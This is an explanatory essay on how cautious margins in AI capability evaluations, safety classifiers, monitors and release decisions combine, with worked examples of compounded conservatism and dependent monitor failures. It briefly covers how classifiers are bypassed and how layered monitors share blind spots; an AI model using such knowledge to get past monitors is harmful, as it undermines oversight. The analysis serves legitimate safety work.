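# How conservative margins compound across layered AI safety measures

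## What a conservative margin is and why margins interact

A safety margin is the gap between what people expect and what they allow for. A traveler who expects a forty-minute drive to the airport and allows seventy has a margin of thirty minutes. An engineer who expects a bridge to carry at most 100 tonnes and designs it to hold 200 has a margin of 100 tonnes. People leave margins because they are uncertain and because an error in one direction is usually worse than an error in the other, as missing a plane is worse than waiting at the gate.

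AI developers also leave margins at several points between training a model and releasing it to the public. Each margin can be sensible by itself, but their joint effect is harder to see, because some combinations make a danger look much larger than it is and others make it look much smaller. Toxicologists and structural engineers ran into this problem decades earlier.

### One model on its way to release

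In September 2026, Anthropic released a new language model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 went to the general public with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, went to vetted people and organizations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the accompanying test report, records caution at three places.

Anthropic first applied caution in its evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Its policy sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. A model crosses one threshold if it could significantly help a person with a basic technical background make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. The evidence on Mythos 5.1 was mixed. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable. Two chemistry experts rated its help as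 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it zero. The testers also worked on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability. Where the model tended to refuse, they took several scores from an earlier version without its harmlessness safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it could not say with full confidence whether the model passed the threshold, and "conservatively treated" it as having done so.

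A monitor is a system that checks a model's inputs, outputs or actions and flags or blocks some of them. Fable 5.1's monitors include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests. Because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than its predecessors, Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" for the cybersecurity classifiers, knowing they would block some harmless work.

The last step was the deployment gate, where a developer decides whether to release, restrict or hold back a model. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 fell short of a higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Because it held that judgment "with some uncertainty", it released the model with the same broad biology safeguards as the earlier Fable 5.

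Most large developers take a similar approach. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research group METR, compares the published policies of twelve companies. Nine include capability thresholds, all twelve include safeguards on deployment, and nine include conditions for halting a release. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), capability thresholds are the most common way AI developers express how much risk they will accept. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how the company kept its own arrangement for the next version, with one model in two forms and strong safeguards on the public one.

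The three places are connected because the evaluators' findings determine how broad the monitor's coverage is and what the people at the gate decide. Doubt about Fable 5.1's biological ability counted once when Anthropic placed the model above the lower threshold and again when it kept the broad safeguards despite placing the model below the higher one. That may be entirely reasonable, since the two thresholds concern different dangers. But if the same doubt lies behind both choices, Anthropic has allowed for it twice.

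### Words for estimates and errors

Suppose the traveler has timed twenty drives to the airport. Eleven took 40 minutes, eight took 70, and one, delayed by an accident, took 160. A best estimate is a central estimate that isn't deliberately skewed in either direction, and 40 minutes is a reasonable one here. The 95th percentile is the value that a quantity has a 95% chance of not exceeding. Here it is 70 minutes, because nineteen of the twenty drives took that long or less. The expected value is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability. It is 58 minutes, well above the typical drive, partly because of the 160-minute drive. If the traveler plans for 70 minutes, she is using a conservative estimate, which deliberately assumes more risk than the evidence suggests is most likely.

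When uncertainty is wide, the average can be far from the typical case. *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an argument for cautious risk estimates in a 1994 National Academies report to the US government, gives an example. Suppose a risk has a median of X, so the true value is equally likely to be above or below X, and is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. The average is then about 14X and the 90th percentile about 19X. Adopting the 90th percentile sounds very cautious, but it is only a little above the average, so a high percentile does not prove that a margin is excessive. Adopting the median would understate the average by a factor of 14.

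A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. If 100 harmful requests arrive and the monitor lets 2 pass, its miss rate is 2%. If 10,000 harmless requests arrive and it flags 300, its false alarm rate is 3%. Even with these low rates, the monitor flags about three harmless requests for every harmful one, because harmless requests are 100 times as common.

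Published figures often measure something close to these rates, but not the rates themselves. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, a figure that mixes justified blocks with false alarms. Later that month, the company retrained a classifier after researchers at Amazon found a way around it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier succeeds against that technique over 99% of the time. This means a miss rate below 1% for one known technique, but the figure doesn't cover techniques that nobody has found yet. The retrained classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. A developer can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms, and must decide how many to accept.

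### Three things called a margin

People use "margin" to mean a conservative estimate, an early trigger or an extra layer of protection. These three things work differently, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion.

Definitions of a conservative estimate vary. IUPAC, the international chemistry union, equates a *conservative assessment of risk* with the worst possible case and adds that decisions based on it "will maximize safety". The European Food Safety Authority uses *conservative assumption* more loosely, to cover any estimate that tends to err on the side of caution, as well as the worst case. A National Academies author defines a conservative estimate as one that the assessor believes is more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it. This last definition is the most useful because it leaves room to ask how far an estimate leans toward overstating the risk.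 It also doesn't assume, as IUPAC does, that decisions based on conservative estimates maximize safety, which is very much in dispute.

An early trigger is a point of action set before the danger point. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" that should go off before a model reaches a critical level of ability. Their purpose is to cover the time between one full assessment and the next, during which models improve. Google calls the gap a "safety buffer" and may adjust the thresholds if progress is so fast that the buffer no longer suffices. The margin in Anthropic's classifiers belongs here as well. Anthropic draws the line for blocking some way inside the territory of requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who slips just past the line still obtains nothing dangerous. (The EU's code of practice for AI models also asks for a safety margin of this general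 type.)

An extra layer is a separate protection that can still work when another has failed. The essay *Safe Design* treats a chain of independent barriers and extra strength, such as a bridge that can bear twice its maximum load, as different ways to gain safety. Doubling a bridge's strength protects against a heavier load than expected. It does little if the ground under the foundations gives way, whereas a second barrier of a different kind might help. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 had several such layers. Training taught the model to decline dangerous requests, classifiers blocked others, and staff looked for patterns of misuse afterwards.

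These margins are in different units, so they can't be added directly. The margin in a conservative estimate is measured in percentiles, the margin in an early trigger in test points or months of progress, and the margin from an extra layer in the share of failures it catches. A developer with all three has no single number for its total caution unless someone works out their combined effect.

### What happens when margins meet

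The simplest interaction is between an early trigger and a conservative estimate. For example, suppose a model becomes dangerous at a test score of 80. One team sets the trigger at 60 to allow for progress between tests. Another team adds 10 points to every score in case the test missed some of what the model can do. A model that scores 50 now reaches the trigger, 30 points below the dangerous score. Each team had a reason for its own margin, but neither chose the combined margin of 30 points.

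Multiplication has stronger effects. In an invented example, an analyst estimates how often people will cause serious harm with a model by multiplying the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds once it has the model's help, and by the share of attempts that get past two monitors, each of which misses 10%.

| Assumptions | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Share past both monitors | Incidents a year |
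|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates; monitors fail independently | 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.01 |
| Attempts and chance of success doubled; monitors fail independently | 20 | 20% | 1% | 0.04 |
| Best estimates; monitors miss the same attempts | 10 | 10% | 10% | 0.1 |

Doubling two of the inputs to be safe quadruples the answer, from one incident in a century to one in twenty-five years. Doubling five inputs would multiply it by 32. Compounded conservatism is the extra caution that results when an analyst combines several conservative estimates in one calculation. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, also calls it "creeping safety". He showed that if each of several independent inputs sits at some high percentile, their product sits at a still higher percentile of the final risk. How much higher depends on the number of inputs, how uncertain each one is, and the percentile chosen.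 The effect can be slight or very large, so knowing that a calculation contains several cautious inputs is not enough to tell whether its result is absurd.

Layers shift the answer in the opposite direction. The 1% in the table's first two rows is 10% of 10%, which is correct only if the monitors fail independently, meaning that an attempt that fools one is no more likely than usual to fool the other. If one disguise fools both, the second monitor adds nothing and the share is 10%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the two extremes for ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if their failures coincide perfectly. Real layers lie somewhere in between. Failures that occur together more often than they would by chance are called dependent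 failures.

In the middle row of the table, the analyst leaned toward caution on both uncertain inputs and arrived at 0.04 incidents a year. If the monitors in fact share their blind spots and the other best estimates are right, the true figure is 0.1, as in the last row, so the "conservative" answer is less than half the true figure. More cautious inputs would have made the answer too high, or correct only by luck. Errors in opposite directions do not cancel reliably, and someone who sees only the final figure cannot tell which error is larger. Neither adjustment helps with a danger that the analyst left out of the calculation.

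### Whether local caution adds up, and who pays

The central question is whether choices that are each cautious on their own produce a sensible level of caution overall, and who is worse off if they don't.

Chemical regulators have faced the same question. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* examines whether conservative assumptions protect health and finds that they do under some reasonable assumptions but not under others. It draws on Talbot Page, who argued in 1978 for weighing the probability and consequences of wrongly calling something safe against those of wrongly calling it dangerous. Page thought that for many environmental risks, the harm could be catastrophic and the benefits were modest, as with a food coloring that people could easily do without. In those cases, he considered a reasonable doubt about safety enough to treat a substance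 as hazardous.

AI models don't obviously fit this pattern. The possible harm may well be catastrophic, but the benefits are not modest, and Anthropic gave up some of them when it launched Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company's head of product management told reporters at the launch that it was being "deliberately more conservative", and that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to a weaker model as a result. In biology the company blocked almost everything. Two months later it rewrote the classifier's rules, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught the dangerous material. If so, much of the original margin was due to an imprecise classifier,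 and better design removed it without a matching rise in misses. Anthropic defends the earlier classifier by saying that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months, which would have affected every user instead of just biologists.

Too little caution harms different people than too much caution does. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have used the model, and they have no say in the decision to release it. The developer bears only part of the harm from either error, through lost customers when it is too cautious and through lawsuits or lost trust when it is not cautious enough.

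How to divide these costs is a value judgment, and stacked margins tend to hide it. The US government's 1990 Regulatory Program objected to chemical risk assessment for this reason, according to a 1991 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The program warned that worst-case assumptions could overstate expected risk by several orders of magnitude and draw money toward trivial dangers. It also held that responsible officials should decide the size of a safety margin, which they could not do if analysts had already built it into numbers that looked purely scientific. An AI developer's margins can be hidden in the same way, in the cutoff for a test score or the setting of a classifier, long before anyone deciding whether to deploy asks how cautious the company means to be.

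## Where AI developers and the EU add margins

Judging how cautious a developer is overall requires finding its margins, which are spread across policies, test reports and classifier settings that different people write. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, is the clearest guide to where developers add margins. Anthropic has since replaced that version, but it covers the whole process from the first test to release.

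### From the first test to the release

Developers' caution starts with the rule for when to test a model for dangerous abilities. Anthropic ran quick automated checks and did a comprehensive evaluation only when a model was notably more capable than the last one evaluated that way. That meant either six months of improvements in techniques such as fine-tuning and prompting, or a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that converts better performance into the extra computing power that would have produced it. Until then, the company relied on older results. Longer gaps between comprehensive evaluations allow more unmeasured growth in capability, which later margins have to cover.

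The caution in Anthropic's tests comes from assuming that an attacker has an unprotected model. Anthropic assumed that attackers might steal a model or trick it past its safeguards, so it tested versions without the training that makes a model decline harmful requests. Testers also considered what a realistic attacker could add through expert prompting, further training, or scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. If this elicitation works, the result is an accurate measure of what a determined attacker could get out of an unprotected model, rather than an overestimate.

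Google takes a similar approach but makes an exception for a model's ability to speed up AI research. Outsiders may work much harder than Google's own testers to get a model's help with a cyberattack, for example, and Google accepts that this calls for conservative tests. But it doesn't expect anyone to work much harder than Google does at speeding up AI research. For that ability, it may also judge a model by how much Google's own research has accelerated. Developers seldom explain why they have left out a margin, and this explanation is reasonable as long as Google is making the most of its models.

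A score measures a model on the day of the test, but people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. Anthropic therefore looked for evidence that a model was "unlikely to reach any relevant Capability Thresholds absent surprising advances" in techniques that a moderately resourced group could use. It left "headroom" in case someone stole the model or fine-tuned it in the months after testing. Evaluators also informally forecast how far scores would rise before the next full round of testing. The company admitted that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

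Alert levels add much of the same margin by lowering the point at which developers act instead of raising the estimate. In April 2026 Google supplemented its alert thresholds with "tracked capability levels", which mark abilities that could contribute to significant but not severe harm. A model that is getting better at biology can now prompt action at two points before it reaches the critical level. OpenAI also sets scores in advance. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, certain results on automated tests indicate that a model may have reached a new threshold, and experts then examine the model more closely.

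Sometimes the evidence is still inconclusive. Anthropic committed to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. It expected that it might do this for a substantial period with models that had not been shown to be close to the threshold. OpenAI has done the same "out of an abundance of caution" when it had no direct evidence that a model had crossed a threshold. The size of this margin depends on the quality of the tests. A developer with poor tests will start treating its models as dangerous earlier than a developer with good tests, even if the models are identical.

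This kind of caution turned out to be right for OpenAI's Astra model. In December 2025, a short Bloomberg report, *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), described the company's decision to plan as though new models could pose a "high" risk. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. However, one correct call is little evidence of how often such caution is wasted, and a developer can learn that only by going back and checking the models it treated as dangerous.

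After a developer decides which dangers a model poses, it has to choose how sensitive its monitors should be and how many layers to use. Anthropic's 2025 policy required several layers and listed more sensitive monitoring as a stopgap for when the full safeguards were not ready. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires classifiers for biological and chemical weapons to be at least as robust as the company's first ones of that type. Monitors block some harmless work and use computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

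The release decision is the last chance to add caution. OpenAI approves a model if the remaining risk is acceptable, "taking into account appropriate safety margins". Google's reviewers must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, and for models at a critical level they need a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. This step can also reduce caution, because Google's reviewers may consider whether another company already offers a model with the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, in which case one more such model adds less risk. Two developers who both reason this way could each use the other's model to justify a release.

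| Where the margin enters | Uncertainty it covers | Form of the margin | Number attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of full evaluations | Growth in ability since the last one | Early trigger | 4× effective compute or six months |
| Elicitation, with safeguards removed | Ability that ordinary testing would miss | Stronger testing, which raises the score | None |
| Allowance for later gains | Better techniques, theft or fine-tuning after the test | Headroom and informal forecasts | None |
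| Alert levels | Growth in ability before the next test | Early trigger | None published in the frameworks |
| "Cannot rule out" treated as "crossed" | Inconclusive evidence | Burden of proof on the claim of safety | None |
| Monitor settings | Misuse that gets past the model's training | Sensitive classifiers and extra layers | None, only a comparison with earlier classifiers |
| Release decision | Whatever risk remains | Judgment that the risk is acceptable | None |

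The only numbers in the table come from the policy Anthropic has replaced. They determine when to test a model, but not how far below a threshold it has to be.

### The safety margin in the EU code

European law obliges the developers of the most advanced models to manage "systemic" risks, such as large cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, sets out one way to comply. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

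Measure 4.1 of the code contains the margin. A developer divides each risk into tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and includes at least one tier that its model has not reached. It then decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". That margin must be appropriate for the risk and must allow for uncertainty about:

- **the sources of risk**, for example because a model may become more capable after the assessment;
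- **the assessments**, because testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability, or because similar assessments have been wrong before;
- **the mitigations**, because people or models may get around the safeguards, switch them off or subvert them.

Under Measure 7.2, the developer must explain in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, why the risks are acceptable. The report must detail the margins, the foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold, and how the developer decided to go ahead. Reporting a margin is better than leaving it known only to the person who set it. But developers have to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

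The code gives no size for the margin and no method for combining the three uncertainties. It is more precise on other subjects. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, for instance, and it describes the outside attackers whom developers should expect as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with a budget of up to €1 million. For the margin, the standard is "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose. The word "necessary" arguably rules out a margin that is far too large as well as one that is too small, but it gives no help in finding the right one. (Signatories must also follow any guidance from the AI Office, so a figure could come from there instead of from the code.)

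The lack of a method for combining uncertainties matters more than the lack of a number. Suppose a developer decides that each of the three uncertainties could double its estimate of a risk. If it applies all three in full, the estimate rises eightfold. If it applies only the largest, the estimate doubles. If it treats them as independent errors that are unlikely to be at their worst together, a standard statistical method multiplies the estimate by about 3.3. A developer could defend any of these results, and they could easily lead to different decisions about the same model. Many developers won't do this calculation, because the code also allows them to express a risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical", which can't be multiplied.

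There is a good argument for leaving the margin's size open, since the risks differ widely and a single figure for both cyberattacks and loss of control would be arbitrary for at least one. But the code also refers to the accuracy of similar past assessments, which suggests a way to find figures. A developer could compare its old test scores with what users later managed to do with the same models. If the scores had usually been about 10 points too low, the developer would have a basis for a 10-point margin.

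The European Commission's code calls for caution in other places too. A developer can skip outside evaluation if a new model is no more dangerous than an older one whose risks it has already accepted, but the comparison needs its own "sufficiently wide safety margin". If the developer can't find qualified outside evaluators, it must account for the extra uncertainty. It must also act if it can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. A developer that follows the code carefully will therefore set several margins for one model and must decide for itself how to combine them.

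### Buffers, alert levels and strong arguments

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included figures of the kind the code lacks. It specified a 6× buffer and required evaluators to spend 1% of compute on elicitation. The company dropped both in October 2024. It explained in the changelog, which its 2026 policy still includes, that specific methods can become outdated and that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they could miss new risks or be "overly conservative" compared with the real danger point.

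The 2025 version still had the headroom and the fourfold trigger. Anthropic completely rewrote it in February 2026, citing the difficulty of acting alone while competitors press ahead. The standard is now a "strong argument". For known biological and chemical weapons, a developer should argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its model. For novel weapons, the argument should hold even against well-resourced groups. The margin is now in how convincing the argument has to be. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic expects to meet some of them but does not promise to meet them all.

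Unlike a buffer, an argument lets its author consider all the evidence together and notice when two allowances cover the same doubt. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the margin has shrunk. The 6× buffer may have been arbitrary, but anyone could have seen a cut to 3×. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem when it warns that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It publishes regular risk reports that assess each threat and the overall risk, and it has outside reviewers examine some of them. These reviewers could notice a weaker argument, though they would have to rely on their own judgment.

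Google still uses a safety buffer but has not published its size. It may make adjustments when models improve quickly, and it can also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. The stated aim is "to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate". This makes sense, because every later model would otherwise also trigger a threshold that was set too low. But a company under pressure to release a model could use the same rule to move an inconvenient threshold, and the framework contains no values that would let an outsider tell whether the change was justified.

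Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California and EU law. When it published that document, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach, but within three months it was rewriting that framework, as Constantin reported. Neither "sufficiently minimized" nor "appropriate safety margins" specifies how large a margin must be.

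In its statements since then, OpenAI has put more weight on evidence. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, called for structured safety documents before any further reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the company's most advanced models. It described full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides the company's defenses into three stages: research, use by staff, and release to the public. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet the company's standards, and the company accepted that demanding stronger evidence slows releases. Like Anthropic,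 OpenAI now builds much of its margin into the standard of evidence it requires. It also relies heavily on layered safeguards, including a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

### One doubt, counted twice or not at all

Several of these margins cover the same doubts, and the result depends on what each team thinks the others have done about them. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when a skilled attacker can get it to solve 65% of a set of tasks. It solves 50% in tests, and everyone agrees that the score would probably be 10 points higher with better elicitation. Its full ability is therefore about 60%, below the threshold.

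The evaluators add the 10 points and report 60%. The people deciding on the release know that tests tend to understate ability, so they also add 10 points. They reach 70% and restrict a model that should have passed.

A later model solves 58% of the tasks in tests, so its full ability is about 68%. This time the evaluators report the raw score, because they know that the release team applies a margin for weak elicitation. The release team reads that the elicitation was thorough, assumes that the 58% already includes a margin, and adds nothing. It then releases the model without the safeguards it needs. In both cases, the teams were right that the margin should be 10 points but wrong about whether the other team's number included it.

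| | Score in tests | Evaluators add | Release team adds | Figure at the decision | Full ability | Outcome at a 65% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted twice | 50% | 10 points | 10 points | 70% | 60% | Restricted without need |
| Left out | 58% | Nothing | Nothing | 58% | 68% | Released without needed safeguards |

The published policies make it possible to count the same uncertainty twice. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. In the same paragraph, it adds "appropriate safety margins", such as treating a model as over the threshold when it can't rule that out. Doubt about elicitation could easily be what prevents OpenAI from ruling it out. The European Commission's code requires evaluators to minimize the risk of weak elicitation, and also requires the safety margin to allow for it. Google allows for later gains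 in ability when it sets its alert thresholds, and its reviewers may consider those gains again when they assess the remaining risk.

Two margins for the same uncertainty can both be justified. Better elicitation reduces the likely error but doesn't remove it, so a margin for the remaining error is sensible. In the example, the evaluators' 10 points were a best estimate, and the true gap might have been 15. The release team could have added another 5 points for that possibility without double counting. Its mistake was to add the full 10 again, as if the evaluators had made no correction. When a policy requires a margin but doesn't specify its size, a reader can't tell whether a developer has covered the remaining error or counted the same error twice.

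Omissions are harder to spot, because the final figure doesn't show that an allowance is missing. Reasonable rules can also lead to them. Anthropic's 2025 policy set no fixed pass mark for red-teaming, in which testers try to break through the safeguards, because the right mark would depend partly on how good the monitoring was and how quickly the company could respond to a breach. A few breaches do matter less if monitors catch them at once, but the red team might rely on strong monitoring to justify passing a system that lets some attacks through, while the monitoring team accepts a higher miss rate because the system passed red-teaming. Anthropic had some protection against this, since the same report had to cover both red-teaming and monitoring, and the same two executives decided whether to approve it.

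OpenAI relies almost entirely on monitoring after release to allow for uncertainty about manipulation. It considers many of the risks, such as large influence campaigns, easier to deal with this way than by testing a model beforehand. That may be correct, as a campaign involves many accounts and messages that no test of a single model would reproduce. But the people who set up the monitoring then have to add the safety margin that evaluators add for other dangers. If they believe that evaluators have already screened out the most manipulative models, neither group will have allowed for the risk.

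A developer can guard against both errors by recording, next to each figure, which uncertainties it already allows for and by how much. Measure 7.2 of the EU code comes close to requiring this because it calls for details of the margins, but a developer could list every margin without mentioning that two cover the same uncertainty.

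## What happens when conservative estimates are multiplied

Recording which uncertainties each estimate covers prevents double counting. But even when four teams each make a reasonable allowance for a different uncertainty, the product of their estimates can be far more cautious than any of them intended. How much more depends partly on whether the estimates tend to be wrong together.

### Four estimates and their product

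Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often people will cause serious harm with a new model. It multiplies the number of serious misuse attempts a year by the probabilities that the model's help is decisive, that the safeguards miss the attempt, and that harm follows. The numbers below are invented, but researchers at SaferAI estimate risk in much the same way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage it does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

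People are usually uncertain about such factors by a multiple rather than a fixed amount. If the best estimate is 10 attempts a year, the true number might as easily be 20 as 5. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, describes this kind of uncertainty. The standard deviation of that logarithm measures how wide the uncertainty is. In the example, it is 1 for every factor, so the 95th percentile is 5.2 times the median. The example also assumes for now that the factors are independent, so learning that one is higher than expected doesn't change the estimates of the others.

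| | Median | Expected value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misuse attempts a year | 10 | 16 | 52 |
| Chance the model's help is decisive | 0.02 | 0.033 | 0.10 |
| Safeguards' miss rate | 0.05 | 0.082 | 0.26 |
| Chance that harm follows | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| **Product of the four figures above** | 0.001 | 0.0074 | 0.72 |
| **True figure for the overall risk** | 0.001 | 0.0074 | 0.027 |

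The medians multiply to the true median of 0.001, or one incident in a thousand years. The expected values also multiply correctly, to one incident in about 135 years. But the four 95th percentiles in the last column multiply to 0.72, or nearly three incidents every four years, while the true 95th percentile is 0.027.

Suppose the developer will release the model only if it is 95% confident that the risk is below 0.1 incidents a year. The model passes easily, since the true 95th percentile is 0.027. But a developer that multiplied the four cautious figures would get 0.72 and withhold the model. Or it might try to cut the safeguards' miss rate to a seventh of its present level, which would mean more false alarms for users.

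### How far the percentile moves

In 1994, Bogen derived a general formula for the size of this effect when the factors are lognormal, because he thought it would explain compounded conservatism better than the particular examples people often cited. The derivation uses the normal score *z*, which is the number of standard deviations by which a percentile lies above the median of a bell curve. For the 95th percentile, *z* is 1.645. The function Φ converts a score back into a percentile, so Φ(1.645) = 95%.

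1. Let the logarithm of each factor have mean μ and standard deviation σ. At the chosen percentile, the factor's logarithm is μ + *z*σ.
2. Multiplying factors means adding their logarithms. The logarithm of the stacked figure is therefore Σμ + *z*Σσ, where Σ means the sum over all the factors.
3. The logarithm of the true risk also follows a bell curve, with mean Σμ. When quantities are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add, so the standard deviation of the total is √Σσ².
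4. The stacked figure lies *z*Σσ above the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation of the total gives its score, and its percentile is Φ(*z*·Σσ/√Σσ²).

If all *n* factors are equally uncertain, the formula simplifies to Φ(*z*√*n*). With four factors at the 95th percentile, the z-score doubles from 1.645 to 3.29, which is about the 99.95th percentile. The risk then has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being higher than the stacked figure.

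This happens because independent errors partly cancel. If there are more attempts than expected, the miss rate may still turn out lower than expected. Stacking adds the standard deviations in full, as if every factor had to be bad at the same time. The chance that all four factors exceed their 95th percentiles together is one in 160,000. The overall chance that the risk exceeds 0.72 is higher, at one in 2,000, because other combinations can also push it that high, such as an extremely high number of attempts with a moderately high miss rate.

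Multiplying two factors, each estimated at its 95th percentile, gives the 99th percentile of their product. With ten such factors, the chance that the true product exceeds the multiplied estimate is about one in ten million. Four factors at the 75th percentile give about the 91st, and four at the median give the median. Below the median the effect reverses. Four factors at the 25th percentile give about the 9th, so an analyst who is slightly optimistic about every factor ends up very optimistic about the overall risk.

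*Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) compares two measures of the excess. One is the percentile that the stacked figure reaches, here the 99.95th. The other is a ratio, *F*, which is the stacked figure divided by the actual value at the chosen percentile. Here *F* is 0.72 divided by 0.027, or about 27.

The two measures can give very different impressions. If the log standard deviation of every factor were 0.1 instead of 1, the stacked figure would still be at the 99.95th percentile, but *F* would be only 1.4. An overestimate of 40% may not matter much to a developer whose limit is ten times higher. A developer needs the ratio to know how much its caution raises the estimate, and the percentile to know how unlikely the assumed outcome is.

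Cullen also examined five published simulations and found that caution compounded dramatically in some cases and less noticeably in others. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* objected to the official US methods for toxic-waste sites because they compounded caution in this way.

### Probabilities have a ceiling

The lognormal distribution is only an approximation for probabilities, because it has no upper limit and a probability can't exceed 1. In the example, the 99th percentile for the chance that harm follows would be 1.02. The error is small here, since capping the three probabilities at 1 lowers the expected value of the risk only from 0.0074 to about 0.0071. With higher medians or wider uncertainty, it could be serious. Murray and colleagues avoid it by using beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1, for their probabilities.

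A probability can't exceed 1, and this ceiling also limits how far caution can compound. If the best estimate of a probability is 0.6, caution can raise it by at most two-thirds, whereas an estimate of the number of attackers can grow tenfold or more. In the cyberattack study, nine human experts gave estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest that the ceiling may explain the difference. A reviewer looking for the largest hidden margins should probably check the quantities first.

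A low probability, however, can be overstated by a large factor. The cyberattack study assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to a model's dangerous abilities. It leaves out safeguards because determined attackers could still get around them, though it notes that safeguards could be added as another factor. In the example, that assumption is equivalent to raising the miss rate from 5% to 100%, which makes the median risk 20 times higher, compared with 5.2 times higher from using a 95th percentile. The assumption may be reasonable, but it can easily outweigh every other margin in the calculation.

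### Unequal uncertainty and shared causes

The basic example shows close to the worst compounding possible for four independent factors, because all four are equally uncertain. If one factor accounts for most of the uncertainty, being cautious about the other three adds little. Suppose the number of attempts has a log standard deviation of 2, while good data have reduced the other three to 0.1 each. The stacked figure is 0.044, compared with a true 95th percentile of 0.027.

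Correlation also reduces compounding. It measures how strongly quantities rise and fall together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the logarithms of the factors are correlated, the bad cases tend to occur together, so the true 95th percentile rises toward the stacked figure.

| Case | Product of the 95th percentiles | True 95th percentile | Ratio *F* | Percentile the product reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
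| Four independent, equally uncertain factors | 0.72 | 0.027 | 27 | 99.95th |
| One factor accounts for most of the uncertainty | 0.044 | 0.027 | 1.6 | 97th |
| Correlation of 0.5 between every pair | 0.72 | 0.18 | 4 | 98th |
| Perfect correlation | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1 | 95th |

When factors are correlated, the total variance includes a term for every pair. If four factors each have a log standard deviation of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 4 + 12 × 0.5 = 10. The stacked figure's z-score is then 1.645 × 4/√10, or about 2.08, which is about the 98th percentile. With perfect correlation, the four factors behave as one, and the stacked figure stays at the 95th percentile.

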